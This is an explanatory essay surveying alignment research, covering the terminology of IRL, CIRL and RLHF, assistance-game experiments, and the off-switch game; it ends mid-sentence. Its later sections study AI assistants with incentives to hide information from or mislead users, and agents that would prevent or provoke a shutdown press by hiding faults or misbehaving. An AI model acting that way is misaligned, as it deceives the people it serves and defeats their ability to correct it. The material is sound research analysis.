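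The most confusing case is the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook published by the French organisation CeSIA. Its section *Learning from imitation* lists both IRL and CIRL as ways to implement imitation learning. The section later contradicts this list by correctly warning readers not to conflate IRL with imitation learning, because IRL looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations and an AI may then find better ways to maximize it.

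CeSIA's description of CIRL is less accurate. It says the human is a teacher who gives feedback on the agent's actions "in the form of rewards". In the formal game, the human never sends the robot a reward, and the robot never sees one. The game would be much easier if it did. In the kitchen where a cook wants either soup or a sandwich, the robot could learn which she wants from a single reward of 1 after making soup. A student who learned CIRL from this passage would think of it as ordinary reinforcement learning with a person supplying the rewards, and would miss that the robot has to work out the goal from the person's behaviour.

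Writers can also equate a problem with a formal model of it. Bhat and colleagues write, accurately, that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally defined the value alignment problem as CIRL. But if CIRL is the definition, anyone who approaches value alignment differently seems to be working on something else. That would include Bhat and colleagues, because their experiments let the person and the robot have different reward functions and CIRL doesn't. Toussaint avoids this problem by calling CIRL "just one possible formulation" on the slide about it.

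### A label kept after the method has changed

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) describes PbRL algorithms as "learning reward functions from human feedback", and its subtitle is "Preference-based RL without a Reward Function". The two seem to contradict each other. They wouldn't have in 2017, when PbRL meant learning from relative judgments and a learned reward was optional. By 2023 the definition had narrowed to the most popular kind of method, so the subtitle had to mark a method without a reward function as an exception.

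"Without a reward function" also needs some care. Hejna and Sadigh train a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking an action in a state. For a given policy, the reward for the action itself can be recovered by subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ is the discount. For example, suppose that finishing a sandwich is worth 3 to the cook and slicing the bread earns nothing by itself. With γ = 0.9, slicing bread has a Q-value of 2.7, and the reward for slicing is 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. Hejna and Sadigh put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model where the reward would normally go. They don't train a separate reward model, but a reward function is still implicit in what they do train, as it is in DPO.

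The name "RLHF" no longer fits everything it covers. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has a unit called *Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback*. Its readings include the DPO paper, although DPO uses no reinforcement learning. They also include Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and an AI model uses them to judge responses, so much of the feedback isn't human. BlueDot therefore adds "(or AI)" to the title, which is clumsy but accurate, because plain "RLHF" would lead readers to think that a person had judged the responses.

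"Assistance game" is also starting to be used more broadly. Shallow Review, an online overview of AI safety research, has an entry called *Assistance games, assistive agents*. Two of the papers it lists are about assistance games in the ordinary sense, including AssistanceZero, in which an assistant helps people build in Minecraft. The entry also lists "Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards", which belongs to a line of work on empowerment. There, the assistant tries to increase a person's influence over what happens next without trying to learn what she wants to do with it. In the kitchen, such a robot might clear the counter and put both the bread and the tomatoes within reach.

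This grouping is defensible because an assistance game defines what counts as helping but leaves open how the assistant computes its actions. An empowering robot might do well in the game without ever estimating the cook's reward function. But it would have no belief about which dish she wants, so an argument that relies on the robot being uncertain about her goal would not apply to it.

The entry's theory of change has a different problem, which is that it could just as well describe RLHF. It covers what can go wrong when people take part in training a model, and tools that make it easier for the model to learn what they want. It leaves out the main attraction of an assistance game, the machine's ability to keep learning after training while it works for someone.

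### Texts that keep the terms apart

BlueDot Impact's *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence*, a resource page from an earlier version of its course, distinguishes IRL from RLHF in one sentence, saying that IRL infers preferences from people's behaviour while RLHF collects them by asking people directly. Students are also expected to be able to explain why developers of modern systems don't usually use IRL to learn human wishes. The later version's unit on feedback lists no readings on IRL, and neither version lists any on assistance games.

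*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda that also surveys the field, distinguishes IRL from CIRL by how the person behaves. In IRL, she is oblivious or indifferent to the learner, an assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to change. In CIRL, which the agenda treats as the same thing as assistance games, she wants to help the learner and may become a better teacher. However, the agenda calls the machine in an assistance game an "observer", although the machine also acts, and may do so before it has finished learning. The word could lead a reader to conclude that such a game is IRL with a more helpful demonstrator.

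The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji et al., 2023) clearly separates CIRL from RLHF. It puts RLHF under policy learning and CIRL under scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. CIRL is an odd fit for that category, because the human in CIRL knows her reward function and the difficulty is that the robot doesn't, whereas scalable oversight is needed when the human can't tell whether the robot has done well.

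The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020) also separates IRL from assistance games. It covers IRL in the chapter on reinforcement learning and assistance games in the chapter on decisions that involve several agents, under non-cooperative game theory. That classification is correct in game theorists' terms, but it may surprise readers who know assistance games as "cooperative IRL".

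Van Roy uses "RLHF" loosely but distinguishes carefully between learning from a fixed set of choices and learning while making decisions. Most of the notes are about the first, fitting a reward function to those choices. A section on online learning returns to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Van Roy suggests that the story could have ended well if the genie had known it was unsure what the king wanted and asked whether he meant food as well. Van Roy cites the CIRL paper only in this section, for a machine that learns about the reward while it makes decisions.

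The same notes also explain, unusually clearly, that people comparing two clips often judge each by where it seems to be heading, which the standard model ignores. Van Roy's example is an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent got stuck at the top of the ladder, which Van Roy attributes to a learned reward that made reaching the top a goal in itself. A newer model, by Marklund and Van Roy, adds the value of the final state to each clip's score, so that an algorithm can learn separately what people want and what they think will lead to it. Two datasets of "human preferences" can therefore call for different models of the human, even if both consist of comparisons.

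McGill's lecture separates learning from data, where the machine has trajectories to copy or explain, from learning from feedback, where it has none. Despite the slide on DPO, the lecture also gives the strongest reason for distinguishing preferences from rewards, by showing that some sensible preferences can't be expressed by any reward function.

The example comes from a hydroelectric plant in Quebec. Suppose the operators want above all to avoid flooding, and care about the water level in a second reservoir only when two plans are equally safe. Now try to write this as a reward function. A flood costs F, and a better water level is worth W. A plan that guarantees the better level but raises the chance of a flood by p will be preferred whenever

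pF < W.

If F is 1,000 and W is 1, the machine will accept any extra risk of flooding below one in a thousand. Making F larger lowers this threshold but never removes it, whereas the operators would accept no extra risk at all. Colaco-Carr and colleagues showed in 2024 that an optimal policy still exists for preferences like these, so a machine could in principle learn one from comparisons, but not by fitting a reward function first. Defining PbRL as learning a reward from comparisons, as Toussaint does, leaves this case out.

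### Which differences the wording hides

The frameworks differ in what the human supplies, what the method assumes about her, what it outputs, whether learning stops before acting begins, and whether the acting system holds a belief about the goal. The table shows, for each text, which of these differences a reader could miss by relying on the wording.

| Text | How it groups or defines the terms | Difference a reader could miss |
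|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | IRL learns from demonstrations, preferences or both | What the human supplies |
| Urgun and Gungor | The introduction has IRL and preference learning both using demonstrations | What the human supplies |
| Hejna and Sadigh | PbRL learns a reward, except in their own method | What the method outputs |
| *AI Alignment* | CIRL is a form of scalable oversight | What the method assumes about the human |
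| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | IRL and CIRL differ in whether the person wants to help | Whether learning stops before acting begins |
| Toussaint | "Inverse RL" is the title for CIRL, IRL and PbRL | What the human supplies (title); what the method outputs (definition of PbRL) |
| McGill | IRL and preferences share a lecture but not a definition | What the method outputs (slide on DPO) |
| Van Roy | RLHF can mean any learning and use of a reward | What the human supplies |
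| Brown | Reward learning is IRL | What the human supplies |
| *Imitation Learning* | Preferences, RLHF and DPO come under imitation | What the human supplies |
| UC San Diego | RLHF is a reward model followed by policy optimization | None |
| BlueDot Impact | DPO and AI feedback come under RLHF in the later unit | What the method outputs |
| CeSIA | CIRL is imitation learning with rewards as feedback | What the human supplies; whether the system holds a belief about the goal |
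| Russell and Norvig | IRL and assistance games are in separate chapters | None |
| IEEE | IRL is a family of imitation learning | What the method outputs |
| Shallow Review | Assistance games include empowerment and are about training | Whether learning stops before acting begins; whether the system holds a belief about the goal |

Differences in the data are the easiest to lose but fairly easy to recover, because a paper's methods section normally describes what people were asked to do. Mistakes about whether learning stops, or whether the finished system is uncertain about its goal, are harder to notice. Most of the sixteen leave these points out rather than get them wrong. McGill's lecture, the *Imitation Learning* notes and BlueDot's readings all go from demonstrations or comparisons to language models without covering assistance games. A student could finish any of them without reading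 about a machine designed to keep learning what a person wants while it works for them. If she later read that "value learning" makes AI systems uncertain about their goals, she might well assume this meant RLHF.

### Why machine learning is prone to this

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt criticise overloaded terminology, a general problem in which researchers take a term with a precise technical meaning and use it for something else. Their example is "deconvolution", which in signal processing means undoing a convolution, an operation that blends each point of a signal with its neighbours. An early deep-learning paper used the word in roughly this sense. Later researchers applied it to any network layer that enlarges an image in a certain way, whether or not the layer undoes anything, so a new paper that mentions deconvolution could mean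 either.

The meaning of "inverse reinforcement learning" has broadened in a similar way. The term first meant recovering a reward from behaviour, then also covered methods that used such a reward to imitate an expert, and in Brown's slides it extends to fitting a reward to rankings. Each step was small, and each new method had something in common with the one before.

Lipton and Steinhardt also borrow Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for words that carry several meanings at once. "Preference" is a good candidate, since it can mean a judgment comparing two clips, everything a person wants, or, in the McGill lecture, a mathematical ordering of possible outcomes.

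They tentatively suggest that this happened because the field grew so fast that there were too few experienced reviewers, and because researchers gain more from attention and citations than from careful scholarship. Neither explanation fits lecture slides very well, since nobody reviews them and few people cite them.

The teaching materials point to more ordinary causes. Lecturers have to fit several methods into an hour or two under one title. They also borrow material from each other. Brown credits two other instructors for some of the slides, and the McGill lecture includes thanks to eight people and a page from someone else's paper. Borrowed slides keep their original terminology, so one lecture can contain several people's definitions.

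The shared mathematics also contributes to the blurring. Brown uses Jeon and colleagues' single formula for comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, so a student could reasonably think that the three methods need only one name. But the formula describes how to learn from what a person did, and it is the same whether the machine then stops learning or continues.

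## Do assistants built as players in assistance games behave differently?

Assistants trained through assistance games behave differently in at least one demanding task. An assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained this way built about a quarter of each Minecraft house for its simulated user, while assistants trained by imitation built about 3%. But the researchers did not compare it with a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the same behaviour, such as asking useful questions, also appears in language models whose developers used only parts of the assistance-game framework.

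### Building a house without the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues made a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubic blocks. In their version, a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The two can't talk, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the person builds and breaks.

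Placing or breaking a block earns both players 1 point if it brings the house closer to the plan, and costs them 1 point if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant gives probability p to a certain block belonging in a certain place. Placing it now is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is a gain of 0.4 at 70% and a loss of 0.2 at 40%. With about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, most early guesses about details are bad bets. Some jobs need little knowledge of the plan, though. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out.

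Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practises with a simulated human. The researchers built eight models of human players and compared them with real players, who on average had finished 80% of a house after ten minutes. A model trained only to score well had finished 99% by then, but it predicted people's actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions much better, but their small mistakes added up, and the best of them had finished only 41%. The most realistic kind, called piKL, starts from imitation and uses planning to choose actions that are both human-like and effective. The piKL model the researchers chose for their main comparison had finished 75%.

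### Separating prediction from action

The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that is also common in RLHF. The assistant barely helped, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to place almost none. It built 7% of the house after a lot of tuning, which included rewarding it only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

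The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result of each move and the rules for winning, but the assistant isn't given the plan or the person's next action. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network to estimate, from the history of the game, which assistant actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each location, and what the person will do next.

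To choose an action, the assistant simulates one, samples a human response from the network's predictions and computes the resulting state. It scores the step by averaging the reward over the predicted plans. It repeats this many times, searching further ahead along the branches that score well, and favours the action it simulated most often.

The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house when paired with an imitation-based human model, and cut the model's building actions from 200 to 158. The PPO assistant was a player in the same assistance game, so the framework alone guarantees very little about how much an assistant helps.

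The search mattered for training but not afterwards. When the researchers switched it off and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well, although it no longer consulted its explicit predictions of the plan. Memory mattered much more, since an assistant trained without the part of the network that remembers earlier steps contributed roughly nothing. So the finished assistant has to keep track of what the person has done, but it can help her without consulting an explicit belief about her goal. Its uncertainty may exist only implicitly in the network's memory, which makes run-time goal uncertainty harder to verify than the formal definition suggests.

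### The comparison with language-model training

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how developers train language models. For the "pretrained" assistant, they generated 10,000 games played by a simulated human, removed the plans, and trained a network to predict the human's next action. This assistant acts when it predicts that action with high confidence, like a code-completion tool. For the "fine-tuned" assistant, they trained the network further to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build without seeing the plan. The table shows the results with the piKL human model.

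| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

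Fine-tuning by imitation is only the first stage of RLHF. The researchers left out the later stages because they are hard to apply to this game. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a judge can't easily say whether a step to the left was better than a step up. They also say that in language models, fine-tuning alone can come close to RLHF. These reasons are reasonable, but they leave AssistanceZero without a comparison to full RLHF. The fine-tuned assistant learned to help from nine recorded games, while AssistanceZero practised at length with a simulated person and received the true reward. The gap between them could come from reinforcement learning, which RLHF also uses, rather than from treating the human as a player.

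### Does an assistance game remove the reason to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF gives an assistant an incentive to deceive its evaluator, and that an assistance game doesn't. In RLHF, a broken program gets as much reward as a working one if the person judging it can't tell that it's broken, so hiding an error message can raise the score. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what that person wants, so a broken program gets little reward even if they are pleased with it.

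Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give an example that supports this. An assistant tries to install some software on a machine that keeps no log, and has a 50% chance of success. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth

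0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5,

so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns on the log first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and they earn 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures.

They describe RLHF itself as an algorithm for solving an assistance game in which the human's only move is to pick the better of two attempts. On this view, the incentive to deceive arises because RLHF estimates the reward from what the human could see when she judged, then optimizes that estimate.

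But an assistance game needs some way to compute the reward during training too. In Minecraft, a program compares the house with the plan. Most requests to a chatbot come with no such plan. For these, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a second language model a description of the task and having it judge the whole conversation. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge. The paper claims only that there would be "less incentive for deception", which seems right. For coding, it suggests scoring the assistant on tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs she would miss.

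The Minecraft experiments did not include any of this. The assistant had no way to hide a block from the person, so its good behaviour doesn't show whether it would deceive someone if it could.

### When an optimal assistant hides information

An assistant that perfectly maximizes what a person wants sometimes still has a reason to hide things from her. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if it gives the human less information about the situation than another available action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find several incentives for such actions, which arise under different conditions.

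An assistant may hide some information to convey something more important. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of the versions of a software package that she can install. Only the assistant knows which of them will work with the rest of her system, and it can't send her a message. Its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list so that she can pick any that remain. This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can tell her what it knows at no cost. Whether the deletion counts as hiding also depends on the definition. If she knows that the assistant always filters the list this way, she learns more from the short list than she would have from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the person and the assistant can act optimally without the assistant hiding information in this broader sense, which accounts for what the person knows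 about the assistant's behavior.

An assistant may also distort what a person sees to find out what she wants. In another example, someone is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics chips, and it doesn't know which she prefers. If she picks whichever computer looks better now, the assistant learns nothing about that preference. So it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. This is much closer to what most people would call deception. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't remove the incentive, because she is the one with the information it lacks. The incentive goes away if they can both communicate freely, or if she is willing to use her choice to signal her preference.

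Human error is another reason. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual with the exact values or a summary that identifies only which setting is better.

| What she reads | What she chooses between | Chance that she chooses correctly | Average reward |
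|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 1 and 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 7 and 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual earns 3.86 on average, slightly less than the summary, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake. Neither player has private information here. The result depends on taking the Boltzmann formula literally as a model of human error, but a long manual plausibly does sometimes lead to worse choices than a short one.

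Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average reward. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant knew more that the shopper didn't. When the shopper chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, in effect choosing for her.

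They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, only with more uncertainty. Few users will know an assistant's policy that well. They also doubt that free communication solves the problem in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. So the argument by Laidlaw and colleagues holds for one kind of deception, making bad work look good. It doesn't imply that the assistant will show the person everything. Someone who catches an assistant withholding a warning can't tell from that alone whether it is helping her or covering something up.

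### How close to optimal can an assistant get?

The results on hiding information are mostly about optimal assistants, which nobody knows how to compute for large problems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how close to optimal an efficient algorithm can get in their repeated game, where the person's goal can change every round.

They measure the shortfall as assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned),

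where someone who knew all the goals in advance picks the best pair. At α = 1 this is the full shortfall, and a smaller α sets a lower bar. Their algorithms meet the bar at α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, apart from a learning cost. That cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, roughly as T^(3/4), so the average cost per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players start with a shared code that links her sequences of actions to assistant policies, the cost grows only as about the square root of T.

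Searching through every pair of policies quickly becomes impractical. With only four actions each and ten possible dishes, a cook and a robot have about 268 million pairs. The algorithms instead exploit diminishing returns. The cook's actions serve as signals, and the robot needs one response to each. The first well-chosen response might suit several dishes. Each further response helps only with dishes that the earlier ones served badly, so it tends to add less.

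The fraction 1 − 1/e is common in problems like this. In the simplest version, you choose k responses one at a time, and the best next choice always closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach the same fraction, but they need a more elaborate method because each human action can have only one response.

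No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP is the class that fast randomized algorithms can solve with only one kind of error. An efficient assistant with a better guarantee would therefore provide a fast randomized method for every problem in NP, including thousands for which researchers have sought a fast method for decades without finding one.

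This limit applies to the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in a particular kitchen or Minecraft house. The guarantee is demanding because it requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, and one that changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

### Helping without inferring the goal

A rival approach, empowerment, does not try to infer the hidden reward. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure a person's influence over later events as the mutual information between her present action and future states, and train an assistant to increase it. If a cook is equally likely to reach for bread or tomatoes, and each leads reliably to a different meal, her action carries one bit of information about dinner. Her action would carry no information about dinner if the robot made soup whatever she did.

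They prove that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment puts a floor under the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational person:

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward).

The proof assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals are not spread evenly, since far more cooks want to make dinner than want to make a mess.

In all three kitchens tested in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, the method beat an assistant that inferred rewards. In the most cramped kitchen, the method scored 91 and the reward-inference assistant scored 39. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69 there, so reward inference was a weak baseline. The human partner was simulated throughout.

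Myers and colleagues themselves raise the objection that people often want to give up options. A family that has a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, and an assistant that protected the family's options might get in the way. A cook who puts all the tomatoes into the soup is also less empowered, but closer to finishing it.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapt the idea to programming. They cut human-written programs at random points and use a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of each is. They then train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If each token has a 90% chance and the threshold is 50%, the assistant writes six tokens and stops, since 0.9⁶ is 53% and 0.9⁷ is 48%. The suggestion stops before an unpredictable token, which leaves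 the real decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to the baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

This assistant defers to the user when her intentions are unclear, as a player in an assistance game might, but it has no model of her goal. The pretrained assistant in Minecraft worked on a similar principle and helped very little. This may be because a Minecraft house has no equivalent of the long runs of code that almost anyone would write the same way.

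Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, with empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward. They use "assistance game" broadly enough to also cover learning from preferences.

### Language models that ask what the user wants

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave open-weight language models planning problems in which a user had told a robot only some of her goals. The models saw the plan she expected the robot to follow and had to name the goals she had left out. None of them asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about how they behave in conversation, because the prompts requested an answer straight away. Prompting them to ask questions first greatly improved the results in some domains. A second language model, which knew the true goals, played the user. The models faced no penalty for asking questions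 and never had to act on what they learned, so the experiment covers only the goal-inference part of an assistance game.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. A small language model could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered in the final text. Training raised this share from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. Without questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model also produced closer matches to a target image, with fewer questions.

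This training has the central feature of an assistance game: the assistant earns reward for satisfying a hidden goal rather than for pleasing a judge. But its estimate of the goal stays implicit in the network. The model also had a fixed number of questions to ask during training, so it never practised deciding when to stop. When the researchers later let it decide, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

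Nguyen-Hien and colleagues represent the estimate explicitly as a list of weighted guesses about the user's intent. On household tasks with hidden preferences, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards, their method was the only one that asked for less clarification overall, because acting and being corrected was often less burdensome than asking. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less as their reasoning effort increased. All the users were simulated, and the assistant looks only one step ahead.

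| Work | What the assistant tries to achieve | Does it hold an explicit belief about the goal? | Does it keep learning about the goal while it works? | People in the user study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The user's hidden plan | Yes, but it can act without consulting it | Yes | 16 |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | The user's intent, minus the cost of messages | Yes | From corrections in question answering; in household tasks it asks everything first | None |
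| Pranav M R and colleagues | The details missing from a request | No | No, it asks before it writes the description | 76 |
| Sikes and Sreedharan | A correct list of goals | No | It never acts on the goals | None |
| Ellis and colleagues | Completing predictable text | No | No | 18 |

None of the five includes a human who adapts to the assistant, as the formal game does. Laidlaw et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both look for the best response to a fixed model of the user. Their assistants can learn from a person's behaviour, but the simulated person never changes her behaviour to teach them. Lazarski and Fisac do model a human who considers the robot's current belief when she acts, but their block-building game is much smaller, with two possible shapes.

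## When does uncertainty about goals lead an AI system to accept being switched off?

An AI system that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to accept shutdown if the person at the switch is likely to make a better decision than it would alone. This holds only if, by the system's own estimates, stopping could be the better option, the person rarely stops it by mistake, and the system has no better way to find out what the person wants. The best-known proof uses a game with one human, one robot and one decision, and small changes to that game can reverse the result.

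### What "corrigible" means

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They set at least four requirements, so obeying an off switch is not enough. The system must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair a broken safety measure, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about it. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

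Research on the off-switch game uses "corrigible" much more narrowly, to describe a robot that gives the human a chance to switch it off before it acts.

Paul Christiano uses "corrigibility" more broadly than Soares and colleagues, for a system that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. In his version, the system does this because it has learned that people want it to. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to hold even if the system had learned the wrong goal.

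Lazarski and Fisac call a robot corrigible if a person can steer it to her real goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. Their game has no off switch. A proof that a system is corrigible in one of these senses therefore doesn't necessarily show that it is corrigible in the others.

### The trouble with a fixed goal

An agent with a fixed goal can usually achieve more of it by staying on. Soares and colleagues studied whether programmers could counter this incentive by giving the agent two utility functions, which score outcomes much as reward functions do. One rewards the normal task and applies unless somebody presses the shutdown button, in which case the other applies and rewards shutting down. They wanted the combined function to make the agent shut down on command, without making it try to prevent or cause a press. They also wanted any agents it builds to obey the button, and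 the agent to pursue its normal task if nobody presses it.

It is hard to decide how much reward to give an agent for shutting down. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 10 for its task, and the programmers are equally likely to press the button or not. The agent can cut the chance of a press to 10%, perhaps by hiding a fault, or raise it to 90%, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Either way it does the task slightly worse, which lowers the reward for the task to 9. The table shows the agent's expected reward in each case.

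| Reward for shutting down | Agent doesn't interfere | Agent makes a press less likely | Agent makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down earns too little, the agent tries to stop the programmers from pressing the button, and if it earns too much, the agent tries to get them to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. In this example, the agent leaves the programmers alone when shutting down earns the same as continuing to run, because it is then indifferent to whether they press the button. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair the button if it stops working.

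### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to keep its off switch working. The robot tries to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how good its planned action would be for her. That value is U, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U but can't tell the robot directly. The robot moves first, and both players receive the same payoff.

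| Robot's move | Payoff if she would switch it off | Payoff if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the chance that she lets an action of value U proceed. The robot's incentive to defer is then

E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the expected value of waiting for her decision minus the expected value of the better of the robot's two options without her.

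If the robot waits, a rational human lets the action proceed exactly when its value to her, U, is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the robot's other two options, acting immediately and switching itself off, because she can choose correctly for each value of U, while the robot must make one choice for all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this argument to prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

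Suppose a robot is about to add chilli to a cook's soup. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the chilli is worth +10 to her and 0.4 that it is worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the cook is rational, she allows the chilli only when she wants it, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 3.2 = 5.08.

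Once an optimal robot can learn nothing more, it in effect replaces its belief about the chilli's value with the mean. It then treats the chilli as worth exactly 2.8, so it expects 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 from waiting for a cook who still makes a mistake 10% of the time.

| Robot's belief about the chilli | Cook's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
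| +10 or −8 | 0 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| +10 or −8 | 10% | 2.8 | 5.08 | 2.28 |
| Exactly 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Exactly 2.8 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.52 | −0.28 |

A robot that is certain of an action's value can only do worse by letting a fallible cook decide whether to switch it off, because by its own estimate any use of the switch would be a mistake.

The result also requires the cook's decision to depend on U. If the robot believed that the cook would stop good and bad actions equally often, as a power cut would, it would never expect waiting to be better than both acting and switching itself off.

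### When people stop good actions by mistake

In the chilli example, the robot still gains by deferring if the cook makes mistakes up to about 35% of the time. The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If it were 99% sure that the cook wanted chilli, it would gain only 0.08 by deferring to her even if she were perfectly rational, and acting at once would be better if her error rate were above about 0.8%.

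Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where π′(U) is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is more attractive if the robot is very uncertain and she responds strongly to how good the action is. It is less attractive if the robot already expects the action to be clearly good or clearly bad and she often overrules it.

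Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any belief about U and any error rate, which can differ between good and bad actions. From their expected values, it follows that deferring beats acting at once when

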